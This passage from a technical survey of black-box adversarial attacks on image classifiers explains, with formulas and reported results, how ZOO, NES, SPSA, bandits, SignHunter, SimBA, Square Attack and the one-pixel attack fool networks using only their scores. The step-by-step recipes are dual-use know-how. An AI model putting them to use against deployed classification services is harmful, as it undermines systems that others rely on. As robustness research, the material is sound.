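3. Select the five pixels that lowered it most. (The published pseudocode sorts them in the opposite order, apparently by mistake.)
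4. Multiply the values of those five pixels by 1.5 in the current image. A value that leaves the valid range wraps around to the other end.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, take the pixels in small squares around the five as the new candidates and return to step 2, for at most 150 rounds. A pixel that has just changed sits out the next 30 rounds.

The wrapping in step 4 can make individual changes large. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a value of 0.8 becomes 1.2 and then wraps to −0.8. The perturbation is small mainly in the L0 sense, because no more than 750 pixels can change.

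Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared the search with the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that shifts every pixel by the same amount in a single step. Their reported error rates include images that the network misclassified before the attack. The table shows approximate success rates that exclude those images, for networks trained without batch normalisation (a common technique that rescales values inside a network).

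| Target | Local search | Fast gradient sign | Pixels changed by local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 97% | 92% | 3.2% |
| STL-10, Network-in-Network | 27% | 80% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 85% | 65% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet, 19-layer VGG | 48% | 72% | 0.6% |

The search beat the gradient attack on two of these targets and clearly lost on the others. Since the search changes a few pixels a lot and the gradient attack changes every pixel, the comparison doesn't show which is stronger in general. The search looked much better on networks with batch normalisation, but the gradient attack failed on every image for four of them, including one on which the search succeeded almost every time. An attacker who can see the whole model should not do worse than one who can't, so those failures probably reflect a weak choice of gradient attack more than the strength of the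 search.

The search could also push the true class out of the model's top K predictions. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan believed no earlier attack on deep networks had done this. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 97% for K = 1 to 59% for K = 4.

The search's main weakness was the number of queries it needed. On a 224 × 224 image, the first round alone takes about 5,000. Later rounds take up to 500 each by the experimenters' count, so a failed run could approach 80,000, although overlapping squares reduce the total. The results report time per image instead of query counts, and successful ImageNet attacks took 10 to 74 seconds. The search also has the weakness of any objective based only on the true class's probability.

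### The surrogate route

At the end of 2016, the best-known way to attack a deep network without access to its internals was to train a surrogate model and attack that, without using the target's scores. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) reasoned that the strongest attacks follow gradients, which can't be computed without the model's parameters. An outsider therefore couldn't use those attacks on the target directly, but could use them on the surrogate and hope that the same images would fool both models.

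Their attacker needed only labels. In one test against a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the classifier label them and trained a surrogate on the results. They then used the surrogate's gradients to generate new inputs, had those labelled too, and repeated this until they had 6,400 inputs. The surrogate was only 67% accurate, yet 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it also fooled the target. Starting instead from 150 standard test images raised this rate to 84.24%. Both rates are for an L-infinity budget of 0.3, which is large, though people could still read the digits.

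The method seemed to need far fewer queries than a search. Once the surrogate was finished, Papernot and colleagues used it to attack 10,000 images without further queries to design the perturbations, while a greedy search could use 10,000 queries on a couple of large photographs. The method also seemed to apply widely, since *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended it from neural networks to other kinds of classifier. But success depended on the surrogate and the target making the same mistakes, and an attacker who saw only labels had little information to work with when an image fooled the surrogate but not the target.

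Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan pointed out that their search needed no surrogate model and did not rely on adversarial examples transferring from one model to another. They also described it as an implicit approximation of the gradient, since it measures how much the true class's probability falls when a single pixel changes. This suggested that an attacker might be able to estimate the target's gradient from its scores without knowing its parameters.

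## Estimating gradients from scores, 2017 to 2018

The gradient of an objective gives the rate at which the objective changes as each value in the image increases while the others stay fixed. An attacker can estimate each of these rates by changing one value slightly and observing how the scores change. Several research groups built attacks on this idea in 2017 and 2018, and most of their work went into reducing the number of queries.

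### Measuring one slope

Let f(x) be the objective at image x, say the margin, and let g(i) be its slope for value number i. The attacker raises that value by a small amount h, submits the image, then lowers the original value by h and submits that too. If f is smooth, the two results are

f(x + h·e(i)) = f(x) + h·g(i) + (h²/2)·a + (h³/6)·b + …

f(x − h·e(i)) = f(x) − h·g(i) + (h²/2)·a − (h³/6)·b + …

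where e(i) is a change of one unit to value i alone, and a and b are the second and third derivatives of f with respect to that value. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels f(x) and the term in a. Dividing by 2h leaves the slope and a small error:

[f(x + h·e(i)) − f(x − h·e(i))] / 2h = g(i) + (h²/6)·b + …

This is the symmetric finite difference. Suppose the cat picture has a margin of 0.4200, which falls to 0.4184 when the attacker raises one value by 0.01 and rises to 0.4216 when the attacker lowers that value by 0.01. The slope is (0.4184 − 0.4216)/0.02 = −0.16, so the attacker should raise the value.

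Halving h cuts the error to a quarter, but h can't be made arbitrarily small. With h = 0.0001, the two margins in the example would differ by only 0.000032, a difference that would usually be lost if the service rounded its scores to four decimal places. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) rounded the probabilities to two decimal places without retuning their attacks, and no attack then succeeded more than 28% of the time. They also needed a step 100 times larger with cross-entropy than with the logit margin, because cross-entropy changed less in response to small changes in the input.

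Each slope takes two queries. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries. A one-sided difference, [f(x + h·e(i)) − f(x)]/h, takes about half as many because every slope shares the same f(x), but its error shrinks in proportion to h instead of h². An attack that follows the gradient for ten steps would take about 3 million queries with symmetric differences, or 1.5 million with one-sided ones. At the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Google charged when Guo and colleagues ran their tests, the ten symmetric gradients would cost about $4,500.

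### ZOO

*ZOO* takes its name from zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimising a function using only its values. Mahmood and Rathbun count it among the first widely adopted score-based attacks. At each iteration, the attack picks 128 pixel values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries and updates them immediately, without ever computing a full gradient. The updates use Adam, a standard rule that sets the size of each step from a running record of past slopes. One more query, at the unchanged image, gives the curvature in every measured direction, but a version that used the curvature was usually slower and left larger perturbations.

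The attack has no fixed perturbation budget. For an untargeted attack, it minimises

(L2 norm of the perturbation)² + c × max(logit margin, 0)

Once the label has changed, the second term is zero and the search only has to shrink the perturbation. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. On small images the attack tries up to nine values of c, each requiring another run.

The table compares ZOO with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, on which Chen and colleagues modelled it. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

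| Test | ZOO success | White-box success | ZOO mean L2 norm | White-box mean L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| MNIST, targeted | 98.9% | 100% | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 96.8% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 88.9% | 100% | 1.20 | 0.37 |

On small images, then, scores were almost as good as full access. ZOO also easily beat attacks through a surrogate, the best of which had success rates of 40.6% for untargeted attacks on MNIST and 11.5% for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. The comparison is uneven, though, because the surrogate's training started from only 150 images, while ZOO used far more queries. Bhagoji and colleagues put the number at about 1.5 million for each MNIST image, which has just 784 values, and 510,000 for each CIFAR-10 image.

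For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues had to reduce the number of values they searched. Their target, Inception v3, takes images with 268,203 values. They searched for a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels, with 3,072 values, and enlarged it to full size before adding it to the image. Each attack ran for at most 1,500 iterations and estimated up to 192,000 slopes, which took 384,000 queries at two per slope. That is fewer than the 536,406 queries needed for one full gradient over the original image, but enough to estimate the slope for each value in the small grid about 62 times.

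A coarse grid may not contain any adversarial example. The untargeted attack on the 32 × 32 grid failed on one photograph of a bagel, so Chen and colleagues chose that photograph for a harder test, with "grand piano" as the target. The classifier gave "bagel" 97.0% and "grand piano" 0.0006%. The attack moved to a 64 × 64 grid after 2,000 iterations and a 128 × 128 grid after 10,000, and it measured slopes more often in regions where the perturbation was already large. It first reached the target at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It failed without the coarse-to-fine schedule, and it took about 2,200 more iterations when it did not favor regions with large perturbations. These results come from a single image, so they show that the techniques can help but not how much they usually help.

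### Moving several values together

A simpler way to save queries is to measure values in groups. Bhagoji and colleagues split the image at random into groups of eight values, raised and lowered all eight together, and used the average slope for every member of the group. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which make 384 groups, so estimating a gradient takes 768 queries instead of 6,144.

The average can be badly wrong for individual values. If seven slopes in a group are 0.1 and the eighth is −0.9, the average is −0.025 and the attack moves seven of the eight values the wrong way. The move still helps overall because the eighth slope outweighs the other seven combined.

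The results below are for untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, with an L-infinity budget of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One step, every value measured | 6,144 | 86.0% |
| One step, groups of eight | 768 | 66.8% |
| Ten steps, every value measured | 61,440 | 100% |
| Ten steps, groups of eight | 7,680 | 99.0% |

Grouping weakened the one-step attack considerably but the ten-step attack hardly at all. The groups change at every step, so a value that moved the wrong way in one group can move back in the next.

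### Random directions

The attacker can go further and change every value at once. Let u be a list of random numbers, one per value in the image, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Submitting x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small constant, measures the slope of f along u:

[f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] / 2σ ≈ u(1)·g(1) + u(2)·g(2) + … + u(d)·g(d)

where d is the number of values. To turn this one number back into a list of slopes, the attacker multiplies it by u. Entry i of the result contains g(i)·u(i)², which averages g(i) because u(i)² averages 1. It also contains terms such as g(j)·u(j)·u(i), which average zero because u(i) and u(j) are independent. Any single estimate is mostly noise, but the average of many approaches the true gradient. With q directions the estimate is

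ĝ = (1/q) × sum over the q directions of {[f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] / 2σ} × u

and costs 2q queries, whatever the size of the image. The attacker chooses q.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reached this estimator through natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising functions without derivatives. NES works with F(x), the average of f over a cloud of noisy copies of x. If π(θ) is the probability density of a copy θ = x + σu, then

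∇F(x) = ∫ f(θ) ∇π(θ) dθ = ∫ f(θ) π(θ) ∇log π(θ) dθ = E[f(x + σu) × u] / σ

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to x and E the average over u. The last step holds because log π(θ) is a constant minus ‖θ − x‖²/2σ², whose gradient is (θ − x)/σ², or u/σ. The derivation never differentiates f, so the method works even if the objective has kinks or jumps.

This formula is very noisy when used directly. With a margin of 0.42 and σ = 0.001, each sample contributes about 420 × u, nearly all of which comes from the margin itself and carries no information about slopes. Pairing each u with −u cancels that part and gives the paired estimator above.

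σ also controls how much the attack smooths the objective. A larger σ blurs small bumps and makes differences in score easier to detect, but the estimated gradient then reflects a wide neighbourhood instead of the current image. Ilyas and colleagues used a σ of 0.001, which gives the noise an L2 norm of about 0.5 over the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 image.

*AutoZOOM*, from May 2018, made the same switch within the ZOO approach, replacing single coordinates with *AutoZOOM* (2018)'s average over q random directions.

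### The NES attack with limited queries

The complete attack repeats three steps:

1. Draw 25 random directions and submit both members of each pair, 50 queries in all, to estimate the gradient of the target class's probability.
2. Move every value in the image by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its estimated slope. (The attack also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps.)
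3. Project the image back into the perturbation budget by clipping any value that has moved too far.

Using only the gradient's signs suits an L-infinity budget. It also helps with saturation, because the sign of a tiny slope is still usable if the service returns enough digits to reveal it.

In the main test the attack had to turn each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures into a randomly chosen class on Inception v3, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a cap of one million queries. It succeeded on 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. (The same paper attacked classifiers that reveal only the top score or the label, which took many more queries.)

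Ilyas and colleagues described NES as two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO, but they did not compare them directly. ZOO used up to 384,000 queries per image, about 33 times the NES median, even though its untargeted goal was easier. Some of this gap reflects a difference in task, because ZOO also had to minimise the L2 norm and continued doing so after the label had changed, whereas NES could stop at its first success within a fairly generous L-infinity budget.

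The high success rate also depends on the high query cap. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) tuned NES for untargeted attacks on the same network and allowed only 10,000 queries. NES then failed on 22.2% of images under an L-infinity budget and 34.4% under an L2 budget. Successful attacks averaged 1,735 and 2,938 queries, respectively.

### SPSA and the choice of directions

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method from 1992, uses nearly the same estimator, but each entry of u is +1 or −1 with equal probability. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used it as an attack to test defences. Some defences process the image in ways that make gradients unavailable or useless, so a white-box attack can fail even though adversarial examples exist. SPSA needs only the final scores.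 One network that compressed each ImageNet picture as a JPEG before classifying it had 15% accuracy against examples made for the unprotected network and 0% against SPSA.

On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under a white-box gradient attack. Only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under the gradient attack, which suggests that the network's robustness wasn't merely due to masked gradients. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), a paper on adversarial training, used the same check and found 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under a gradient attack.

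Uesato and colleagues also compared three estimators on 100 ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 2 on a scale from 0 to 255 and up to 300 steps. The table shows the accuracy that remained, so lower means a stronger attack. (The original caption calls the figures success rates, apparently by mistake.)

| Difference estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
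| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Using normal or ±1 random numbers made no practical difference. Random directions did much better than single coordinates, but this version of ZOO lacked the small grid and the other techniques that Chen and colleagues had added for ImageNet, so ZOO could do better than the last column shows.

On CIFAR-10, Bhagoji and colleagues found that SPSA, which uses random directions, succeeded on 88.0% of images with 7,680 queries, while groups of eight succeeded on 99.0% with the same number. Their SPSA attack took about 4,000 steps with one pair of queries each, and they found it sensitive to σ and step size. More directions per step might have helped, since large batches in the ImageNet test were more reliable in the end, although they took longer to find their first adversarial examples.

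### Why a poor estimate is enough

The gradient estimates in these attacks are very inaccurate. A common measure of accuracy is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

In a space with many dimensions, q random directions are almost perpendicular to one another, and the estimate can only contain the part of the gradient that lies along them. Suppose the gradient has length 1. Its squared components along any full set of d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a randomly chosen axis captures 1/d on average, and q axes capture q/d. The squared cosine equals the captured share. When q is much smaller than d, therefore,

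expected squared cosine ≈ q/d

For a 224 × 224 image, which has 150,528 values, sampling 100 directions gives a ratio of directions to values of 0.00066. The cosine between the estimated and true gradients is then about 0.026, an angle of 88.5 degrees. The NES attack on Inception v3 had an even lower cosine, just under 0.01, because it used only 25 directions for 268,203 values.

The estimate still points slightly in the right direction. If the differences are accurate, the dot product of ĝ and the true gradient is the average of the squared slopes along the q directions, which can't be negative. A small enough step along the estimate therefore never makes the objective worse, apart from the distortions caused by taking signs and clipping.

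Each step has a small component along the gradient and a large random component. Over many steps, the components along the gradient add up, while the random ones largely cancel. If the gradient stayed the same, 100 steps with 100 new directions each would be equivalent to one estimate from 10,000 directions, and the cosine between the total movement and the gradient would rise from 0.026 to about 0.25. The gradient does change as the image moves, but gradually. *Prior Convictions* measured a cosine of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive steps of an NES attack.

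The attacker can also use a much larger perturbation than an exact gradient would require. An L-infinity budget of 0.05 on 268,203 values allows an L2 norm of up to 25.9. Carlini and Wagner, who could see the exact gradient, needed an average of only 0.96 to reach an average target on the same kind of network. If the scores changed linearly with the input, a perturbation that used the whole L-infinity budget would need a cosine of only 0.96/25.9, or 0.037, to have the same effect. By the calculation above, 231 steps of NES would reach about 0.15. These figures are rough, because networks aren't linear and clipping undoes some of the movement, but they make it much less surprising that such bad estimates work. An attacker with a tight L2 budget needs a better estimate.

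*Prior Convictions* tested a one-step attack that used the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the values in each image and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of the signs were right. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the network misclassified more than 60% of 1,000 random ImageNet images, though that figure may include images it already misclassified before the attack. Knowing 20% of the signs is also far more information than NES gets from one step, so the result better reflects the combined effect of many steps than the effect of any single one.

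### How the cost grows with dimension

Before these attacks appeared, mathematicians had studied how many more steps optimization takes without gradients. Nesterov and Spokoiny proved in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* that methods using random normal directions usually need at most about d times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues found in *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization* that with two function values per step, the error after a given number of steps is at most about √d times larger than with gradients. The error in their setting shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so reaching the same error again takes at most about d times as many steps. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case.

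These results assume that the function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, and that there is a limit on how steep it is or how quickly its slope changes. A classifier's margin is not convex, so the theory guarantees only that the search will approach a point where the objective is nearly flat, and the label may not have changed there.

The promise is also much weaker if the objective can have kinks. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give a bound for this case as part of their analysis of a defence. With the defence switched off, it becomes

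average squared gradient of the smoothed objective ≤ √[4·d³·L⁵·R / (ε′·T)]

where L is the steepest slope allowed, R the perturbation budget, ε′ how far smoothing may shift the objective, and T the number of steps. To keep the same guarantee when d doubles, T must grow eightfold. For a 224 × 224 image, d³ is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, yet NES usually succeeded on larger images in a few hundred steps. The bound covers the worst function that fits the assumptions, and the attacker only has to cross a nearby boundary, not find a flat point.

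In all of these results, d is the number of values that the search can vary, which can be smaller than the number in the image. ZOO's small grid cut it from 268,203 to 3,072. This works because the attacker already knows that smooth perturbations can fool a network. *Prior Convictions* proved that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, a classical way of reconstructing an unknown list of numbers from too few measurements. It also proved that an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient can't expect to do much better with the same queries. Using far fewer queries would therefore require predicting part of the gradient or searching without estimating it.

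## Random search and the fall in query counts, 2018 to 2024

ZOO used up to 384,000 queries on an ImageNet photograph, and NES averaged 1,735 on the images it attacked successfully within 10,000 queries. By the end of 2019, Square Attack averaged 197 queries against the same network design, with the same perturbation budget, and failed on 0.3% of images, compared with 22.2% for NES. Attackers had no more access to the model than before, but they needed fewer queries because they built in assumptions about images and networks, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to need the same change. Most of the new attacks also no longer estimated the gradient's size.

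### Reusing the previous gradient

Although NES is nearly optimal for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that attackers do have some. Successive gradients are similar, and so are the slopes of neighbouring pixels. Their bandits attack uses both facts. (The name comes from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the result of the action they chose.)

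The attack keeps a running guess at the gradient, v, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random direction u and form two versions of the guess, v + δu and v − δu, where δ is a small constant.
2. Add a small multiple of each version to the current image and submit both results.
3. Shift v towards the version that helped more, by an amount proportional to the difference in the objective.
4. Move the image along v, bring it back within the perturbation budget if necessary, and keep v for the next round.

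NES uses 50 queries for each estimate and then discards the estimate. Bandits uses two queries per round, so each correction is very rough, but it adds to the corrections from earlier rounds.

The attack exploits the similarity between neighbouring pixels by storing one number per colour for each square tile of the image. With a 50 × 50 grid of tiles, v has 7,500 values instead of 268,203. The table shows untargeted results on Inception v3 with at most 10,000 queries per image. The query counts cover only the images that NES also broke.

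| Attack | Failures, L-infinity | Mean queries, L-infinity | Failures, L2 | Mean queries, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, reusing the gradient | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Bandits, reusing the gradient and tiling | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

Reusing the gradient halved the failures under the L-infinity budget but helped much less under L2, where most of the gain came from tiling.

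### Searching only the corners

Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, searched only perturbations that change every value in the image by +ε or −ε, where ε is the L-infinity limit. If the objective were a linear function of the image, the best perturbation would have this form, with each sign given by the slope for that value. They chose this restriction because most values in the perturbations from a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 had ended at the limit.

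The number of corners is still astronomical, so the search begins with large blocks. On ImageNet, it divides a 256 × 256 grid into blocks 32 pixels wide, which gives 8 × 8 blocks in each of three colours, or 192 choices. Every block starts at −ε. The search then works as follows:

1. Measure how much the objective would improve if each block alone switched to +ε.
2. Switch the block with the largest gain.
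3. Measure the next-best block again. If its new gain still beats the old figures for all the others, switch it too. Otherwise, put it back in the list with its new figure.
4. When no switch to +ε helps, use the same procedure to look for blocks that should return to −ε.
5. Split every block into four and repeat until the label changes or the queries run out.

(In practice, the search handles 64 blocks at a time so that it can start changing the image before it has measured all of them.)

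Step 3 avoids the most queries. Suppose three blocks have gains of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. After switching the best one, the attacker remeasures the second-best and finds that its gain has fallen to 0.03. That is still above 0.01, so the attacker switches it without querying the last block. This shortcut still picks the block with the largest gain if gains only shrink as more blocks switch, a property called submodularity.

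Classifiers don't always have this property. Moon and colleagues give an example with two values in which switching one value raises the objective by 0.57 if it is switched first, but by 1.43 if the other has already been switched. But in their tests on CIFAR-10, greedy searches reached objective values similar to those of a white-box attack, so violations may not matter much in practice.

In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the corner search succeeded on 98.5% of images and averaged 722 queries, compared with 94.9% and 1,030 for bandits. The difference was larger for targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, where the corner search averaged 7,485, NES 16,284 and bandits 26,421. Bandits also had the lowest success rate of the three, at 92.3%, even though Moon and colleagues tuned its settings for the task. The advantage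 of bandits over NES in untargeted attacks therefore doesn't seem to carry over automatically to targeted ones.

### Flipping blocks of signs

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduced SignHunter a few months earlier. SignHunter also chooses between +ε and −ε. It starts with an arbitrary set of signs, flips them all, and undoes the flip if the result is worse. It then does the same with the first half of the signs, the second half, each quarter, each eighth and so on.

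Suppose an image has only four values, with slopes of −3, −2, 1 and 2 in some small unit, and the attacker wants to lower the objective:

| Signs | Change in objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + | −2 | Starting point |
| − − − − | +2 | Undo |
| − − + + | +8 | Undo |
| + + − − | −8 | Keep |

All four signs are correct after four queries. Each flip works like a vote among the values in the block, in which values with steeper slopes count for more. The method saves queries when most of the values in a block need to change together.

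Once the blocks have shrunk to single values, SignHunter has tested every sign individually. If the objective is close to linear, it then does at least as well as the white-box fast gradient sign method. But reaching that point takes more than 536,000 queries for an Inception v3 image, so the guarantee can't explain why SignHunter succeeded on 98% of images within 10,000 queries, with an average of 579. For most images, getting the signs roughly right in large blocks must have been enough.

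SignHunter did worse with an L2 budget of 5, failing on 23% of images while bandits failed on 11%. SignHunter changes every value by the same amount, so an L2 budget of 5 allows a change of less than 0.01 to each of the 268,203 values. Bandits can concentrate its changes where they matter most.

Both of these corner searches also test full-size changes, whereas NES compares images that differ only slightly. Every query in a corner search is therefore a possible adversarial example, and the scores usually change more between queries. This should make the searches less sensitive to rounding than attacks that depend on small differences.

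### Plus and minus steps

SimBA uses small steps but doesn't estimate a gradient. The attacker begins with an orthonormal basis, a set of mutually perpendicular patterns that each have length one. At each step, the attacker picks an unused pattern at random and multiplies it by a fixed step size. The attacker then tries adding the result to the input, then subtracting it, and keeps a change only if the true class's probability falls.

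Random search relies on the decision boundary being close in many directions, so that the attacker doesn't have to choose among them carefully. For a test image on ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues found that 73% of single-pixel patterns lowered the true class's probability when either added or subtracted. With smooth waves from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), the figure was 98%, and the probability fell faster. The DCT version of SimBA starts with only the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds more if those run out.

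Because the patterns are perpendicular, the L2 norm of the perturbation after T accepted steps of size s is at most s × √T. With the step size of 0.2 used in the experiments, 625 accepted steps give a norm of at most 5. With double the step size, the same bound would be reached in a quarter as many steps.

SimBA never revisits a pattern, so it can't undo a step that later turns out to be unhelpful. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SimBA's success rate stopped rising once its perturbations had used up the L2 budget, while the bandits attack and Square Attack kept improving.

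A more sophisticated basis doesn't seem to help much. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tested one built from the main patterns in networks' gradients. That basis easily beat single pixels, but it did about as well as the DCT basis, and sometimes slightly worse. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the DCT basis had no advantage over single pixels, averaging 353 queries against 322.

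### Square Attack

Square Attack also searches without gradients, but it can overwrite its earlier changes. It is a form of random search, a method that the Soviet researcher Leonard Rastrigin described in 1963. The L-infinity version works as follows:

1. **Start with stripes.** Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, choose +ε or −ε at random for each colour and change the whole stripe by that amount.
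2. **Choose a square.** Take the current side length from a fixed schedule and place the square at a random position.
3. **Recolour it.** For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random and give every pixel in the square that change from the original image. Clip any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
4. **Accept or reject.** Submit the image. Keep the new square if the margin is lower than the best so far, and otherwise restore what was there before.
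5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The squares shrink as the search goes on. They start by covering 5% of the image, and this share halves at set points. For a 224 × 224 image and a limit of 10,000 queries, the schedule gives these side lengths:

| From iteration | Share of the image | Side of the square, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
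| 200 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

The attack starts with large squares, which make big changes while the image is far from the decision boundary, then uses smaller ones to refine the result. Its only setting is the share of the image that the first square covers, and the exact choice isn't critical. On ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on every image with starting shares from 1.25% to 40%, averaging fewer than 140 queries at each share.

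Suppose ε is 0.05 and the attacker proposes a square that sets each pixel's red value to ε below its original value. One pixel in the square had an original red value of 0.60, which a stripe had raised to 0.65, so it drops to 0.55. Its neighbour also started at 0.60, but a different stripe had already lowered it to 0.55, so it doesn't change. A dark pixel with an original red value of 0.02 would fall to −0.03, so the attacker clips it to 0. The attacker chooses the signs for green and blue separately, also at random.

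The attacker then submits the image and compares the margins. With invented scores, this proposal and the next one might give:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.21 | |
| First proposal | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Accept |
| Second proposal | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.12 | Reject |

The second proposal lowers the score for "cat" further, but it lowers the score for "dog" slightly more, so the margin is worse than before. The attacker restores the previous colours in that square and tries another.

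An L2 budget needs a different update because a larger change in one place leaves less for everywhere else. The L2 version picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed budget to add a pattern in the other. The pattern has two strong centres of opposite sign that fade towards the edges. Before clipping, every candidate uses the whole budget.

### Why squares suit convolutional networks

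Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the choice of squares by how convolutional networks process images. The first layer slides filters over the image, each of which combines the pixels in a small window, perhaps 3 × 3. A filter's output can change most when every pixel in its window changes. The attacker should therefore arrange a fixed number of changed pixels to fill as many complete windows as possible.

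A 6 × 6 square of pixels contains 16 complete windows for a 3 × 3 filter. Other rectangles with the same 36 pixels contain fewer, with 14 in a 4 × 9 rectangle, 10 in a 3 × 12 strip and none in a 2 × 18 strip. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of pixels, an approximate square always contains the most complete windows.

Using a single sign per colour helps because neighbouring slopes tend to be similar. Suppose all 2,500 slopes in a 50 × 50 square equal 1. Moving every value by 1 in the same direction has a total effect of 2,500, up or down. If each value moves in a random direction instead, most of the effects cancel, and the total effect has an average size of about 40.

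The argument is only a guide because it concerns the largest possible change in the first layer, not the final label. But Andriushchenko and colleagues tested each choice separately on ResNet-50, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. Every version succeeded on all the images, so the query counts are directly comparable.

| Pixels changed | Signs | Starting point | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
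| Scattered | Random for every value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for every value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Squares and matching signs both matter a lot, while the stripes mainly reduce the median query count. Even changing scattered pixels took fewer queries than the bandits attack, which averaged 727 on the same network and failed on 1.4% of images. Part of the improvement therefore comes from making full-size changes and keeping those that help.

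The random stripes are sometimes enough to change the label. On VGG-16, an older ImageNet network, the median was one query, so the first random pattern worked for at least half of the images. The attacker needed the scores only for the harder images, where the search had to continue.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved that a version of the attack that picks a random sign for every value eventually reaches a point where the objective is nearly flat. The proof does not cover the faster version, which picks one sign per colour. In that version, the effects of changing an even-sized square would cancel if, for example, the gradient alternated like a chessboard. Real gradients are usually smooth enough for this not to matter.

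### Changing only a few pixels

An attacker with an L0 budget must decide which pixels to change as well as how to change them. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) uses the smallest possible budget, changing one pixel to any colour. Each candidate is five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values.

The attack uses differential evolution, starting with a population of 400 random candidates. In each round, it creates 400 children, each by taking one existing candidate and adding half the difference between two others. (The published formula adds the two instead of subtracting them, apparently by mistake.) It then compares each child with one parent and keeps whichever scores better. Because a child can replace only that parent, the search can keep exploring several parts of the image at once.

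With up to 100 rounds, one run can take 40,400 queries. On CIFAR-10, the researchers ran the attack towards each of the nine wrong classes and counted an untargeted success if any run worked, so one image could take more than 360,000 queries. Changing one pixel fooled three networks on 64% to 73% of images from a version of the dataset that already contained blurred and damaged pictures. With the original CIFAR-10 images and a more restricted attack, the rates were 23% to 35%. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the attack succeeded on 16% of images.

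Some of these successes may involve images the network misclassified before the attack. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) repeated the attack with the same settings but counted only images the network had classified correctly.

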